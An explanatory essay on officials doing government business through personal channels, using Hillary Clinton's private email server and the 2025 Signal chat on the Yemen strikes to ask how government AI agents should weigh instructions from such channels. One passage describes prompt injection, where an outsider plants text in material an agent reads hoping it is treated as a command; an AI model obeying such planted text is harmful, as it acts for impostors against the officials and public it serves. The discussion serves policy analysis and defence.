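# Official Business on Personal Accounts, and Whether Government AI Should Act on It

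## What an official channel does

Officials in many countries do some of their government work on private email accounts, messaging apps and personal social-media pages. Their agencies have also begun to use AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and these systems may receive instructions from officials' personal accounts. Suppose an agriculture ministry uses such a system to manage farm grants. It can read messages sent to the grants team, hold or release payments, and write to applicants. At 9:40 on a Friday night, after everyone in the grants team has gone home, the system receives a text from the minister's personal phone. The text tells it to hold tomorrow's payment to one named farm and inform the owner that the ministry is reviewing the claim. The number matches the one in the staff directory.

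A civil servant who got that text might wonder whether the minister had lost her phone, whether she knew the farmer, and whether a minister may stop a single grant at all. They might also wonder who else could read the text, and whether anybody would be able to find it next year, when the farmer appeals. The ministry's own systems settle some of these questions in advance, but a private phone settles almost none. Similar questions arose without any AI over Hillary Clinton's private email server, which she used as US secretary of state from 2009 to 2013, and over the Signal group chat in which senior US officials discussed strikes on Yemen in 2025.

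An office is a public post with defined powers and duties, and it continues to exist when its holder leaves. Capacity is the role in which someone speaks. A minister, for example, may also speak as a candidate for re-election or as a private citizen. An official channel is an account, device or system that a public body provides or approves for its business. A personal channel is an account, device or app that an official controls privately, whether or not it is secure.

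The UK government's *Using non-corporate communication channels (e.g. WhatsApp, private email, SMS) for government business* (2023) draws the line slightly differently, sorting channels by whether the department can access the information in them. WhatsApp, Signal, private email, social media messages and ordinary texts fail this test, even on a government phone. Officials may still send significant government information through these channels on a phone the department manages, if they take particular care. On a phone they own and manage themselves, they may do so only in exceptional circumstances and should report it. They may not send secret or top secret material through these channels on any device.

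### Four separate jobs

An official channel identifies the sender, shows that the sender is acting in office, protects the content and leaves a record. Any of these four functions can easily fail without the others, though people may group them together as "secure" or "official" because one login performs them all at once. In each of the invented cases that follow, one function fails and the other three hold.

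A licensing clerk gets an email from her director's private webmail account, asking her to renew a haulage firm's license before the weekend. The email was encrypted in transit, the clerk's mailbox keeps a copy, and a director may properly make such a request, but the sender is a stranger who guessed the director's password. Thieves break into official accounts too, but the agency that issued those accounts can notice a login from an unexpected country and shut the account within minutes, which it cannot do with private webmail.

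Next, suppose a health minister texts a hospital's booking system from her own phone and asks it to bring forward her father's operation. She sends the text herself, nobody intercepts it, and the hospital keeps it, but she is writing as a daughter. Of the four jobs, showing the capacity in which someone is writing is probably the one that official channels do least well. A ministerial mailbox carries the title of the post and passes to the next minister, and staff often read it, so asking for a family favor there is awkward but still possible. The UK rules exempt personal, political, constituency and parliamentary conversations, and they also allow for a chat that "drifts" from one of these into government business. The sender's capacity can therefore change partway through a single thread, and nothing in the app marks where.

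When most people call a channel secure, they mean that it protects the content of messages. Suppose a trade negotiator finds the office system down and uses her private email to send her deputy the lowest tariff she would accept. The message really is from her, she is doing her job, and the deputy files it properly. But the other delegation has been reading her private email since the spring, so it now knows her limit. Hostile actors frequently target private email, as the UK government warns in the same guidance, but apps with end-to-end encryption (which scrambles a message so that only the devices at either end can read it) are likely to be safer than consumer email or social-media messaging. A personal channel can therefore protect content well.

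That does not help with the fourth. Two transport officials use an encrypted app to agree to skip a bridge inspection, with their messages set to vanish after a week. Both are who they say they are, both are acting in their official roles, and nobody is listening in. But when the bridge closes a year later and an auditor asks who made the decision, there is no record to show her. UK officials may use disappearing messages to stop old chats from piling up on their phones, if they still meet their duty to keep records. They can meet it by forwarding, exporting or photographing the significant messages, or by writing down the substance on a government system. The record then exists only if the official remembers to make it and is willing to do so.

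### Who is asking, and whether they may

Even a channel that did all four jobs perfectly would not show whether the minister had the power to order the farm payment. She might lack that power even if she sent the order from her ministry account and was plainly acting as minister. Actual authority is power that law or a valid delegation has given an official over a particular matter. Apparent authority is power that an official seems to have, whether or not anyone granted it. Ministers have a great deal of apparent authority because staff are used to doing what they ask, and few would check the grants statute first. If that statute leaves individual payments to an independent paying agency, the minister has no actual authority over this one. Conversely, a little-known deputy director may hold a signed delegation that covers it.

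In computer security, authentication means checking that a message comes from its claimed sender. Authorization means checking that this person may order the action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that sets standards for online identity, treats authorization as the central question for any service and authentication as the step that establishes who is making the request.

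These checks match the law only loosely. A payments system will authorize the minister if an administrator has put her account on the right list, but administrators can list people the law does not empower and leave out people it does. Neither check tests whether someone is acting in an official or a personal capacity unless it is designed to. The health minister asking for her father's operation would pass authentication, and would also pass authorization if the hospital's list read "minister: may change bookings".

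An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending mail or changing files, as well as answer questions. Downs, writing from within the UK government in *How might AI agents make work visible?*, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act on a user's behalf with that user's permission. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US standards agency NIST add in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that agents make decisions and act with limited human supervision.

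An agent's principal is the person or body whose instructions it should follow. The principal is obvious for an assistant on one person's laptop, but for the ministry's agent it could be the minister, the head of the grants team, the ministry's top civil servant or the ministry as a body, and these may want different things. When South surveyed the available technology in October 2025, no popular protocol supported an agent that serves a group whose members hold different permissions. Booth and colleagues published a draft that asked the public about some of the same problems, namely how to handle delegation when an agent acts on somebody's behalf, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie what it does back to a human who authorized it. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk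 on the November program of an identity-technology conference.

### What government agents do now

The Friday-night text is invented, but nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have adopted AI in some form. In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, made up of officials writing in their own name, sees a shift under way from tools that answer questions to systems that pursue goals, with a person setting the goal and the limits instead of directing each step.

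US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, and had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The count is not specific to agents and covers everything from pattern recognition to chatbots.

The Pentagon probably has the largest official program for providing agents, measured by headcount. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all three million of its personnel can now build their own assistants without writing code. The assistants can perform multi-step tasks and use various data sources, and staff can share them with their teams. DefenseScoop (2026) reported the launch in March. The department's own examples are after-action reports, memos drawn from images, and apps that analyze financial data; none involves an agent acting on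 incoming messages. The department has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to the same site. Lopez reported for the department's news service, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, that the ChatGPT version centers on chat, files and projects.

In *AI Insights* (2026), updated in March, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes agents closer to the ministry's grants system. They draft documents, handle meeting schedules and summarize video calls, and staff with no technical training can configure some of them in plain language. Such an agent can run on a schedule or start when a specific event occurs, presumably including the arrival of a message. The department wants each agent to have a manager's written approval before anyone switches it on and an entry in an internal inventory, and to make no critical decisions without human expert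 insight. It also suggests that a ban on sending automatic reports to a group address may be justified, since the user cannot know everyone on the list. It has no similar rule about whose incoming messages may trigger an agent.

Some agencies already use AI to read incoming email. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* lists Microsoft's Copilot as a tool for prioritizing and categorizing it, with between 1 and 100 licenses. A person still opens each message and decides what to do about it. The Labor Department plans to let AI act on messages as well. It announced in March 2026 that it would use Agentforce, a commercial agent product, at its National Contact Center. According to the trade magazine FedTech (2026), the agent will collect details from people who get in touch, open formal cases, and pass a case to a worker when the person asks. A message from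 outside will therefore change an official file without a civil servant reviewing it first. But the senders are members of the public, and opening a case commits the department to very little.

None of these descriptions includes an agent that takes orders from an official's private phone, but that is weak evidence that no such agent exists. The White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2025) allows agencies to declare AI in common commercial software in bulk, because listing every instance would be impracticable. The Trade Commission's bulk entry consists of a "yes", a product name and a range of licenses. An office could connect a commercial assistant to a shared mailbox and let it act on the messages there, and its entry in the public record could look the same.

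### Talking to people and instructing machines

Officials still use personal channels mostly to talk to other people. Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, says WhatsApp has been an established part of how the UK government works since at least Boris Johnson's premiership, and that Labour ministers and advisers have followed their Conservative predecessors in using it. The government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Independent Review of the Use of Non-corporate Communications Channels in Government* (2026) that it had appointed an independent reviewer in July 2026 to look into the practice.

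In those chats, a person reads the message before anything happens. A civil servant who gets the minister's text about the farm can call her back and recognize her voice. He may remember that her brother owns the land next door, look up the statute, or leave the request until Monday. People do these things unreliably, and impostors fool them every day, but no money moves until someone acts on the text.

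When the text goes straight to an agent that can hold payments, none of this has to happen first. Older software at least required the user to click something or complete a form. An agent, as South points out, may get its instructions as a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread, and has to infer what the sender wants and how much authority the sender has given it. Having a person approve each action would restore some human judgment, but that takes staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agent could well be better at record-keeping, since one that logs every message it receives and every action it takes will leave a better trail than two officials using disappearing texts.

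The two uses can also overlap unintentionally. A British official who receives a significant WhatsApp message, such as one from a minister, should copy or forward it to a government system to preserve a record. An agent that reads that system will find the message among the files. The minister was writing to a colleague and the colleague was filing the message, so neither was instructing the agent. In the hostile version of this, called prompt injection, an outsider plants text in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will treat it as a command. The agent would also be wrong to treat the filed message as an order, even though no outsider is involved and the message carries the minister's real name and comes from a real government address.

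## Hillary Clinton's private email server, 2009 to 2013

Hillary Clinton did not use a State Department email account while she was US secretary of state, from January 2009 to February 2013. She emailed staff, who mainly used government accounts, mostly from a BlackBerry and through a server in the basement of her house in Chappaqua, New York. There is little doubt that she wrote the messages herself or that many of them concerned official business. The arrangement caused problems with delivery, security, record-keeping and the mixing of her private email with the government's.

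The main account of what happened inside the department is *Office of the Secretary* (2016), by the State Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. The report covers five consecutive secretaries, from Madeleine Albright to John Kerry. Clinton and eight former employees refused to be interviewed for it. The FBI did interview Clinton, her closest aides and the men who ran the server, and its July summary, *Clinton E-Mail Investigation* (2016), supplies some of the missing information.

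### Setting it up

Around 2007, Justin Cooper, an aide to the former president, bought an Apple server to handle email for Bill Clinton's staff. Cooper said a technician installed it in the basement of the Clintons' home in Chappaqua, New York, in June 2008. The domain clintonemail.com was registered on January 13, 2009, eight days before Hillary Clinton became secretary of state, with Cooper listed as the contact. She told the FBI that her account was put on this system for convenience.

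The Apple machine was old and delivered mail unreliably, so Cooper brought in Bryan Pagliano, a technician from Clinton's 2008 presidential campaign. Pagliano built a replacement, partly from the campaign's leftover equipment, believing it was for the former president's staff. The two men installed it in March 2009. Cooper never worked for the State Department, but Pagliano joined its technology bureau as a senior adviser in May. Pagliano kept maintaining the server, and the Clinton family paid him for technology work. His supervisors told the inspector general that they had not known he was doing this during working hours.

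The server's security was weak at first. Until late March 2009, it had no certificate to encrypt users' passwords at login. Pagliano later blocked suspicious addresses and tried to read the firewall logs once a month. He considered requiring two-factor authentication for administrators but never set it up.

A message from Clinton's phone went to the server and then across the internet to a state.gov address, where the department's filters examined it like any outside message. Some employees told the FBI that the sender field showed only the letter "H", though Clinton believed that all her recipients could see her address. Few people wrote to her directly. Three aides, Huma Abedin, Cheryl Mills and Jake Sullivan, sent 68 percent of the email she received directly, including messages they forwarded from other officials. Someone who doubted a message from "H" could presumably have asked one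 of the three, but the department's own systems could not have verified it.

The department offered Clinton an official email address at the start, and her staff declined it. Two state.gov accounts did exist for her. One was used to send all employees announcements written by technical staff, and the other held her calendar. She wrote no messages from either one, and for four years she sent her own email from an account the department did not control. On June 28, 2011, the department sent a cable under her name to every embassy and consulate, advising staff to avoid doing official business from personal email. Clinton told the FBI that she did not recall the cable. It was still a valid department notice because the head of diplomatic security had approved it.

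Clinton said repeatedly that the department had allowed her email arrangement. Its policy since 2005 was that staff should conduct day-to-day operations on authorized systems, though the rules left room for occasional personal email. The inspector general found no evidence that she had asked for approval, and the heads of the two bureaus responsible said they would not have given it. *IG Report on Clinton's Emails* (2016), a fact-check, reports that her campaign spokesman, Brian Fallon, then narrowed the defense, no longer claiming that the server itself was allowed, only that personal email was widespread. Fallon said it had not occurred to her that a personal server was so different from a personal account.

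### Spam, filters and a hacking scare

By November 2010 some of Clinton's messages to department employees were not arriving. Abedin suggested either moving her to State email or giving the department her address, so that her mail would stop going to spam. Clinton replied that they should get a separate address or device, but added, "I don't want any risk of the personal being accessible." On its face, this concerns her personal mail, which she was entitled to keep private, though critics have taken it as a wish to hide official business. A second account for official business would have protected her personal mail, and she seems to have agreed to one here. The inspector general does not explain why she never used one.

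In December the department tried to get its own systems to accept her mail. A senior technical official told staff on December 17 that the repair "should trump all other activities". Technicians switched off software meant to block phishing, fraudulent emails that trick people into opening harmful links or giving up passwords. That software ran on the department's systems, according to the updated story in Federal Times, *Clinton server led to security problems for State IT systems*. The Associated Press had first reported that it ran on Clinton's server, but a department spokesman, John Kirby, corrected this within hours.

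Kirby also played down the risk. He said that the troubleshooting involved only one of several anti-spam tools and that nobody had turned the filters off permanently (Fishel, 2016, *State Department Disabled Security Features Blocking Clinton's Private Email*). Neither account mentions any harmful email getting through. Still, the filter was not obviously wrong to block her messages, because an impostor might also write from a small private domain and claim to be the secretary of state. The department could have made her mail easier to recognize by giving her an official address. Instead it relaxed a check that also protected its staff from other senders. One of the people involved called the result a "Band-Aid" that might not fully work.

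Late that year, two employees in the unit that ran technology for the secretary's office raised concerns about Clinton's email with its director, John Bentel, in separate meetings. One was concerned that Clinton's account might contain federal records, meaning recorded information about government business that the law requires an agency to keep. According to this employee, Bentel said that department lawyers had reviewed and approved the system and that the matter was closed. The inspector general found no evidence of such a review. The other employee recalled Bentel saying that the unit's mission was to support the secretary and telling staff never to speak of her email system again.

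Bentel declined to talk to the inspector general. He told the FBI that nobody had raised concerns with him and that he had not known she used a personal account for official business. The second claim is hard to reconcile with his own unit's work that December on mail from her domain. In a 2016 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the FBI described the conflict between Bentel and his subordinates as outside the scope of its investigation. According to the employees, when someone asked whether the system was lawful, the answer was about loyalty to the person it served.

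On January 9, 2011, Cooper shut the server down because he believed someone was trying to hack it. He wrote to Abedin that the attacker had not got in, but he shut it down again later that day after another attempt. The FBI found no sign of a successful break-in from these attacks. On January 10, Abedin told two senior colleagues not to email Clinton "anything sensitive" and said she could explain more in person. The secretary's closest staff knew the channel might be unsafe and dealt with the risk by warning one another informally.

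In March the head of diplomatic security sent Clinton a memo about a sharp rise in attacks on senior officials' private email. On May 13, after she received a message with a suspicious link, two of her staff discussed her fear that someone was "hacking into her email". Hours later she received another such message from the personal account of the department's under secretary for political affairs. She replied the next morning: "Is this really from you? I was worried about opening it!"

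The question was sensible, but Clinton sent it as a reply to the suspicious email. An intruder who controlled the under secretary's account could have answered yes. To confirm the sender safely, she needed to check through a second, official channel, such as a call to the under secretary's office. Department policy required employees to report such incidents, but the inspector general found no evidence that Clinton or her staff had reported the January attacks or the May emails to the department's security staff.

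### "Send nonsecure"

A month later Clinton sent the best-known instruction from the account. On the evening of June 16, 2011, Sullivan promised her talking points. According to The Fiscal Times, she wrote at 7:52 the next morning that they had not arrived. Sullivan explained that staff were having trouble with the secure fax. Clinton replied, "If they can't, turn into nonpaper w no identifying heading and send nonsecure."

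When the department released the exchange in January 2016, Grassley, a Republican, said it appeared to show Clinton ordering an aide to remove the headings from a classified document and send it insecurely. Kirby replied that staff also used secure systems for unclassified material, the Associated Press reported in *Clinton's request for secure fax Plan B sparks accusations*. The subject of the talking points was not public, so readers could not tell who was right.

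The disagreement was over the meaning of "nonpaper." The FBI understood the department to commonly use the word for a document that contains nothing classified and that officials may give to a foreign government without attributing it to the United States. On that reading, Clinton was asking for a new, unclassified version. Both she and Sullivan told the FBI that they understood the instruction this way. Their account is plausible, but both had an interest in it. According to the FBI's summary, Sullivan also did not remember the 2011 email itself, so in 2016 he was explaining what Clinton would have meant by it.

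Nobody seems to have carried out the instruction. The FBI determined that a secure fax went through after her message, and it found no evidence that anyone had created the nonpaper or sent it over the unclassified email system. The State Department also said the document never reached her by email and had apparently gone by secure fax. Judicial Watch (2018), a conservative legal group, published a letter to Secretary Kerry that asked for the fax log and receipt. Those records would be better proof than a failure to find the email.

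In this case the sender was genuine, she was acting as secretary, and the task was official, but the email left unclear what she wanted done. The order was conditional and used a term of art, and a literal reader could have taken it as permission to remove a heading and press send. Sullivan had worked with her for years and could ask her what she meant. An AI agent given the same order, with access to the file and an outgoing mail account, might have sent the wrong version before anyone fixed the fax. Sending the order from an official address would not have prevented that, although an official system could have stopped a classified file from leaving by an ordinary route.

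### Sorting the mail afterward

The department had another chance to move Clinton to an official account in August 2011, when her BlackBerry stopped working properly. A senior official proposed giving her two devices, one of them with a State email account, and pointed out that its messages would be open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on public access to government documents. Abedin replied that two devices did not make "a whole lot of sense". She later told the FBI that moving everything across for a few days would have taken too much work, although nobody had mentioned moving anything in the emails making the offer.

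Clinton left office in February 2013 with the emails still on the private system. The State Department formally requested them in October 2014, and that December her representatives delivered about 30,000 emails, printed on some 55,000 pages. Her lawyers had to separate these work emails from her personal ones after the fact. Heather Samuelson, the lawyer who did most of the sorting, first selected everything sent to or from government and military addresses. She then searched for the names of officials and foreign leaders, and for words such as "Libya". She looked at senders, recipients and subject lines but did not read every message. Most of this sorting would have been unnecessary if Clinton had used a separate official account.

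The emails Clinton gave the State Department were incomplete. The inspector general found no received mail from before March 18, 2009, and no sent mail from before April 13, although she had used personal email for official business during those weeks. The Defense Department supplied 19 emails between her and General David Petraeus that were missing from the set. The FBI found another 18 days with no mail, 14 of which matched outages during two hurricanes. The server was down for 11 days during the second, Hurricane Sandy, in 2012. Pagliano asked the State Department for help, but its technicians told him they could not support a private server.

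Some of the remaining emails cannot be recovered. In December 2014 Mills asked the company that by then ran the server to stop keeping Clinton's older email, but one of its technicians forgot to make the change. On March 4, 2015, a congressional committee investigating the 2012 attack in Benghazi, Libya, issued a subpoena for her emails on that subject. Between March 25 and 31 the technician remembered the earlier request, deleted her archive and used a program that makes files unrecoverable. He told the FBI that he had known he was supposed to preserve the data. Clinton and Mills said they did not know what he had done. Clinton's campaign had earlier indicated that the deletion came before the subpoena, but the FBI's dates, cited in *The FBI Files on Clinton's Emails* (2016), put it after.

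Clinton's main defense on record-keeping was that she wrote mostly to government addresses, so the department already had copies. The defense had some merit. The FBI recovered some of her missing work email from the archived government mailboxes of people she had written to, and Petraeus, one of her correspondents, had used an official account. But the inspector general ruled that sending mail to colleagues was not a proper way to preserve it and that she should have had it printed and filed. When his staff asked for archived mailboxes, some files were corrupt, some were empty and some had passwords nobody knew. Mail to people outside government might leave no official copy. Fallon eventually conceded that the practice had not produced a full record, but maintained that Clinton had believed it would.

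Her other defense, that the department's practices were weak, has more support. The inspector general described "longstanding, systemic weaknesses" that went well beyond one secretary. Staff in the secretary's office printed and filed email only sporadically, and finding those printouts would have meant searching almost 3,000 boxes by hand. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, had last reviewed the office's practices in 1991.

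In a review also titled *Office of the Secretary*, written for a journal of archivists, Bearman (2017) put most of the blame on his own profession for issuing rules that nobody could follow. He pointed out that department employees sent and received more than a billion emails in 2013 and saved 41,749 of them in the approved archive. The secretary's office, by then under Kerry, saved seven. Bearman added that only Clinton's email had survived, because she had kept it outside the department. That overstates the case, since her email had gaps and deletions, but he was right that a state.gov account would not have guaranteed a good archive. It would, however, have left whatever survived in the department's hands. Instead, the department had to ask Clinton for its own records, and her lawyers decided which emails counted as records.

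### What investigators found

FBI Director James Comey announced the bureau's findings on July 5, 2016. According to *Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey* (Comey, 2016), 110 of the roughly 30,000 emails that Clinton had handed over contained information that was classified when sent or received. They belonged to 52 email chains, of which eight contained top secret information, 36 secret and eight confidential, the lowest level. Agencies classified about 2,000 other emails only later. The FBI also found several thousand work emails that Clinton had not handed over, three of which were classified when sent or received.

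The FBI's written summary from the same month gives a higher figure of 81 classified chains, partly because it includes 12 chains from outside the 30,000. Agencies were also still sending in their decisions, and the FBI warned in the summary that the total might change.

Most of the problem would have remained without the private server, although these numbers are often used to measure the harm it did. The department's ordinary email was not cleared for classified information either, so the same messages would have broken the rules on a state.gov account. Many of them began with other officials, some of whom told the FBI that they had been in a hurry and that not everyone who needed the information could get to a classified system. Comey said the server itself made a bad practice worse because it had no full-time security staff, unlike a government department or even a commercial service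 such as Gmail.

Comey called Clinton and her colleagues "extremely careless" but said there was no clear evidence that they intended to break the law, and that no reasonable prosecutor would bring charges. He added that a person who did the same thing could still face security or administrative penalties. The attorney general accepted the investigators' unanimous recommendation, according to the Justice Department's *Statement from Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch Regarding State Department Email Investigation*. One of the laws in question also covers gross negligence, which does not require intent. The FBI told Grassley that, as far as it knew, prosecutors had used that provision against only one person in 99 years, in a case with signs of espionage.

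Whether foreign spies read Clinton's email is still uncertain. The FBI found no direct evidence that anyone had hacked her account, but it never obtained the 13 phones she might have used for email, and it lacked some of the server equipment and logs. It did find that an unknown person had got into the account of one of Bill Clinton's staff on the same server in January 2013. Hostile actors had also broken into the private accounts of people she regularly wrote to and taken some of her messages. FBI Director James Comey thought that a successful attack was possible and that a skilled attacker would probably have left no direct evidence.

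The State Department finished its own security review in September 2019, under a Republican administration. Reviewers examined about 33,000 emails and counted 588 violations involving information classified at the time or later. They held 38 current or former officials responsible for 91 of the violations and could not assign blame for the other 497. They found no persuasive evidence of systemic, deliberate mishandling of classified information, but concluded that using a private system had increased the risk of compromise. The FBI had reached broadly similar findings three years earlier.

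### Powell and Gration

Clinton also said that her predecessors had done the same thing, but only Colin Powell had. Powell, who served under George W. Bush from 2001 to 2005, relied entirely on a personal account for his email. When he arrived, the department's email could reach only other employees, so he had a private line put into his office and used a laptop to write to ambassadors and foreign ministers. Albright did not use email as secretary, and Condoleezza Rice said she did not use it for official business.

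Powell's record-keeping was worse than Clinton's. He kept no copies of his emails and handed none over, and by May 2016 he had not answered a request to ask his email provider what emails might remain. The inspector general found that both secretaries had broken the department's records policies. The National Archives thought that Clinton had at least reduced the damage by handing over her emails, though late.

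Two days after taking office, Clinton emailed Powell to ask about his use of a BlackBerry. He warned her that her messages could become official records if it became public that she used one for work. He said he had got around this by saying little and "not using systems that captured the data". Clinton told the FBI his advice played no part in her decision to use a personal account. She is not known to have written anything about her own email as frank as Powell's account of how he avoided creating records.

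The security comparison favors Powell, though his arrangement may have broken department rules. When he took office, the department already restricted private computers and sending sensitive material over the internet. But senior technology officials knew about his account, and two of them recalled either protecting his connection with a firewall or giving him a department laptop. By Clinton's time the rules were much more detailed, the threat was better understood, and an official system could send email outside the department. The inspector general said her practices had to be judged against those later rules.

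While Clinton was in office, the department applied the later rules to one of its ambassadors. Scott Gration took up his post in Kenya in mid-2011 and issued a policy allowing himself and his staff to use commercial email for daily official business. Security officials in Washington wrote to him in June and offered to send an expert, but he kept using commercial email. On July 20, three weeks after the cable in Clinton's name had warned all posts about personal email, they told him in a formal cable that he must use any working secure tool the department gave him. He still didn't stop, and the department began disciplinary proceedings over this and several other matters. He resigned in 2012 before it imposed any penalty.

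Gration had ignored a direct order. The inspector general found no record of anyone giving Clinton such an order, and the officials who might have done so worked for her. The inspector general treated Gration's case as an example of how the department normally responded once its security staff learned of such a practice, but he found no other senior official whom the department had tried to discipline for it.

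## The Signal group chat on the Yemen strikes, 2025

On March 15, 2025, US forces began air and missile strikes in Yemen against the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement that had been threatening ships in the Red Sea. About two hours earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sent the launch times from his personal phone to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The group included a magazine editor who had been invited by mistake. The chat is public almost in full, whereas investigators had to piece Clinton's email together from several incomplete sources.

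The magazine, The Atlantic, published the chat in two parts on March 24 and 26. A spokesperson for the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, said the thread appeared to be authentic, according to CBS News' *Which Trump officials were in the Signal chat*. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee then jointly asked for an investigation. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General published the result on December 2 as report DODIG-2026-021 (DoD OIG, 2025). The report reproduces The Atlantic's transcript alongside screenshots from Hegseth's phone. The inspector general has no authority over the White House, so he examined only the Pentagon's part.

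### Nineteen accounts

Mike Waltz, the president's national security adviser, created the group on Thursday, March 13, and called it "Houthi PC small group". Signal showed 19 members, including Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, CIA Director John Ratcliffe, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Some accounts showed only a first name or initials, such as "Jacob", "TG" and "S M".

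CBS News counted the names or initials of 18 officials besides the journalist, but "MAR", for Marco Antonio Rubio, was on the list twice. The screenshots from Hegseth's phone show Rubio adding an account named SR, and later the two MAR accounts renamed MR and SR. Both accounts were probably Rubio's, so the 19 accounts, including the journalist's, may have belonged to 18 people. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Who's in charge* (2025) pointed out that nobody from the military was in the group, although the group was discussing a military operation.

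The journalist was Jeffrey Goldberg, The Atlantic's editor in chief. He received a connection request from a user called Michael Waltz on March 11, and two days later Waltz added him to the group. Waltz took "full responsibility" but said he did not have Goldberg's contact details and did not know how it had happened.

Heise's *US journalist allegedly in secret group chat thanks to iOS function* retells the Guardian's later explanation of how Goldberg was added to the chat. Brian Hughes, a spokesman for Trump, had once copied an email from Goldberg into a text message to Waltz, including the signature with Goldberg's phone number. Waltz's iPhone later suggested adding that number to its entry for Hughes, and Waltz did not notice the mistake. Hughes later became the National Security Council's spokesman, so he was a plausible person to invite, but when Waltz selected his name, the chat invitation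 went to Goldberg.

If that account is right, Signal's encryption worked as intended. The app delivered the messages to the phone numbers Waltz had chosen, but one of those numbers had the wrong name attached. The members needed to check who was receiving their messages, while authentication usually concerns who sent them. Nobody in the transcript asks who the extra member was. Waltz could not have made the same mistake on the military's network for secret material, because a journalist would have no account there.

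### "As I heard it"

The group's policy debate lasted less than two hours on Friday, March 14, according to BBC's *Read the messages Trump officials exchanged on leaked Signal thread*. At 8:05 a.m. Waltz told members that a "statement of conclusions", with tasks based on the president's guidance, should be in their "high side" inboxes, meaning their accounts on classified systems.

Eleven minutes later Vance wrote that he thought they were making a mistake. He argued that far more of Europe's trade than America's went through the Suez Canal, and he was not sure the president realized how much the strikes conflicted with his message on Europe. Vance wanted to wait a month, though he was willing to go along with the others. Joe Kent, who represented Gabbard's office, said nothing was forcing the timing. Ratcliffe said a delay would not hurt the CIA's work. Hegseth wanted to go ahead, but he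 encouraged Vance to take his concerns to the president and said they could easily pause.

At 8:45 Vance gave way and told Hegseth, "if you think we should do it let's go." Hegseth replied that he thought they should, but that the president "still retains 24 hours of decision space".

At 9:35, the user called S M wrote, "As I heard it, the president was clear: green light". The rest of the message was about what Egypt and Europe should give the United States in return. Hegseth answered "Agree" at 9:46, and the debate ended. The next message in the transcript is his list of launch times, sent the following day.

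Goldberg took "S M" to be Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff. He was almost certainly right, since a screenshot from Hegseth's phone shows Waltz adding "Stephen Miller" to the group. According to The Atlantic's transcript, Waltz did so during the argument, about an hour before Miller posted.

Emptywheel's *Stephen Miller's presumed babysitting of JD Vance's European animosity and war crimes* (2025), a commentator's blog post, argues that Miller's message is the only evidence in the chat that the president authorized the strikes. That goes a little too far, because Waltz had already mentioned a formal document based on the president's guidance. But nobody in the chat quoted the document, and 44 minutes after Waltz mentioned it, Hegseth still thought the president had a decision to make. Hegseth and Miller could both have been right, since a president can approve an operation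 on Thursday and keep the option of calling it off until Saturday. Readers of the chat cannot tell whether that happened.

Miller was outside the military chain of command, so he could not order a strike, only report that the president had. The recipient of a second-hand order like this has to know who sent the message, what the original speaker said, and whether he has changed his mind since. Miller conceded, with the phrase "as I heard it", that he might have misheard or misread the president. Hegseth's reply adds little, because Miller had written about both the green light and the payment from Europe, and "Agree" could refer to either.

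US forces do not seem to have acted on Miller's message. At 11:35 on Saturday morning, Hegseth had a call with General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East. Nine minutes later Hegseth told the group he had confirmed with Central Command that the mission was a "GO". The inspector general's classified sources also include an email about the dates on which Kurilla met Hegseth and the president, so Kurilla may well have heard the president's wishes directly.

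The actual order therefore probably went through an official channel, with the chat running alongside it. Someone who could see only the chat could not have known this. An AI agent reading the chat would have found a report of presidential approval, the defense secretary's agreement and no objections. To confirm the order, it would have needed the document in the classified inboxes or an answer from the president's office.

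### From a secret email to the chat

Kurilla had emailed the plan to Hegseth's office at 8:54 p.m. on Friday, about 17 hours before the strikes were due. He also sent it to the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer. The email gave the targets, aircraft, weapons and times. It went over SIPRNET, the Defense Department's network for secret material. It was marked SECRET at the top and bottom, with a notice that foreign nationals could not see it. Hegseth's staff put a copy in the papers he received on Saturday morning.

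Hegseth spent that Saturday in a temporary secure room for classified work at his residence at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington. According to the inspector general, two aides were with him, his junior military assistant and his personal communicator. The communicator's whole job is to connect the secretary with senior officials anywhere in the world, by voice or text, on classified or unclassified systems, and one is on duty with him at all times. The aides said Hegseth talked to Central Command over secure systems that day, so he was already using an official channel when he picked up his own phone.

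At 11:44 a.m. Hegseth sent the group a "TEAM UPDATE". The first F-18 jets would take off at 12:15 p.m., and their strike window would open at 1:45. He expected them to be on time because the "Target Terrorist" was at his known location. More F-18s would launch at 2:10, and drones would be over their targets at 2:15. At 3:36 a second round of F-18 strikes would begin and ships would fire the first Tomahawk missiles. He added, "We are currently clean on OPSEC" (operational security), meaning that the plan had not leaked. Kurilla's email contained the same sentence.

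Kurilla sent an updated schedule at 12:55 p.m., and the strikes began at about 1:45. The department has blacked out the new times, and the inspector general described such changes as slight, but nobody corrected the outdated schedule in the chat. Hegseth later explained that he had wanted to give the other officials a heads-up before they notified partner countries and gave interviews, but any who relied on the chat for this were working from the previous night's plan.

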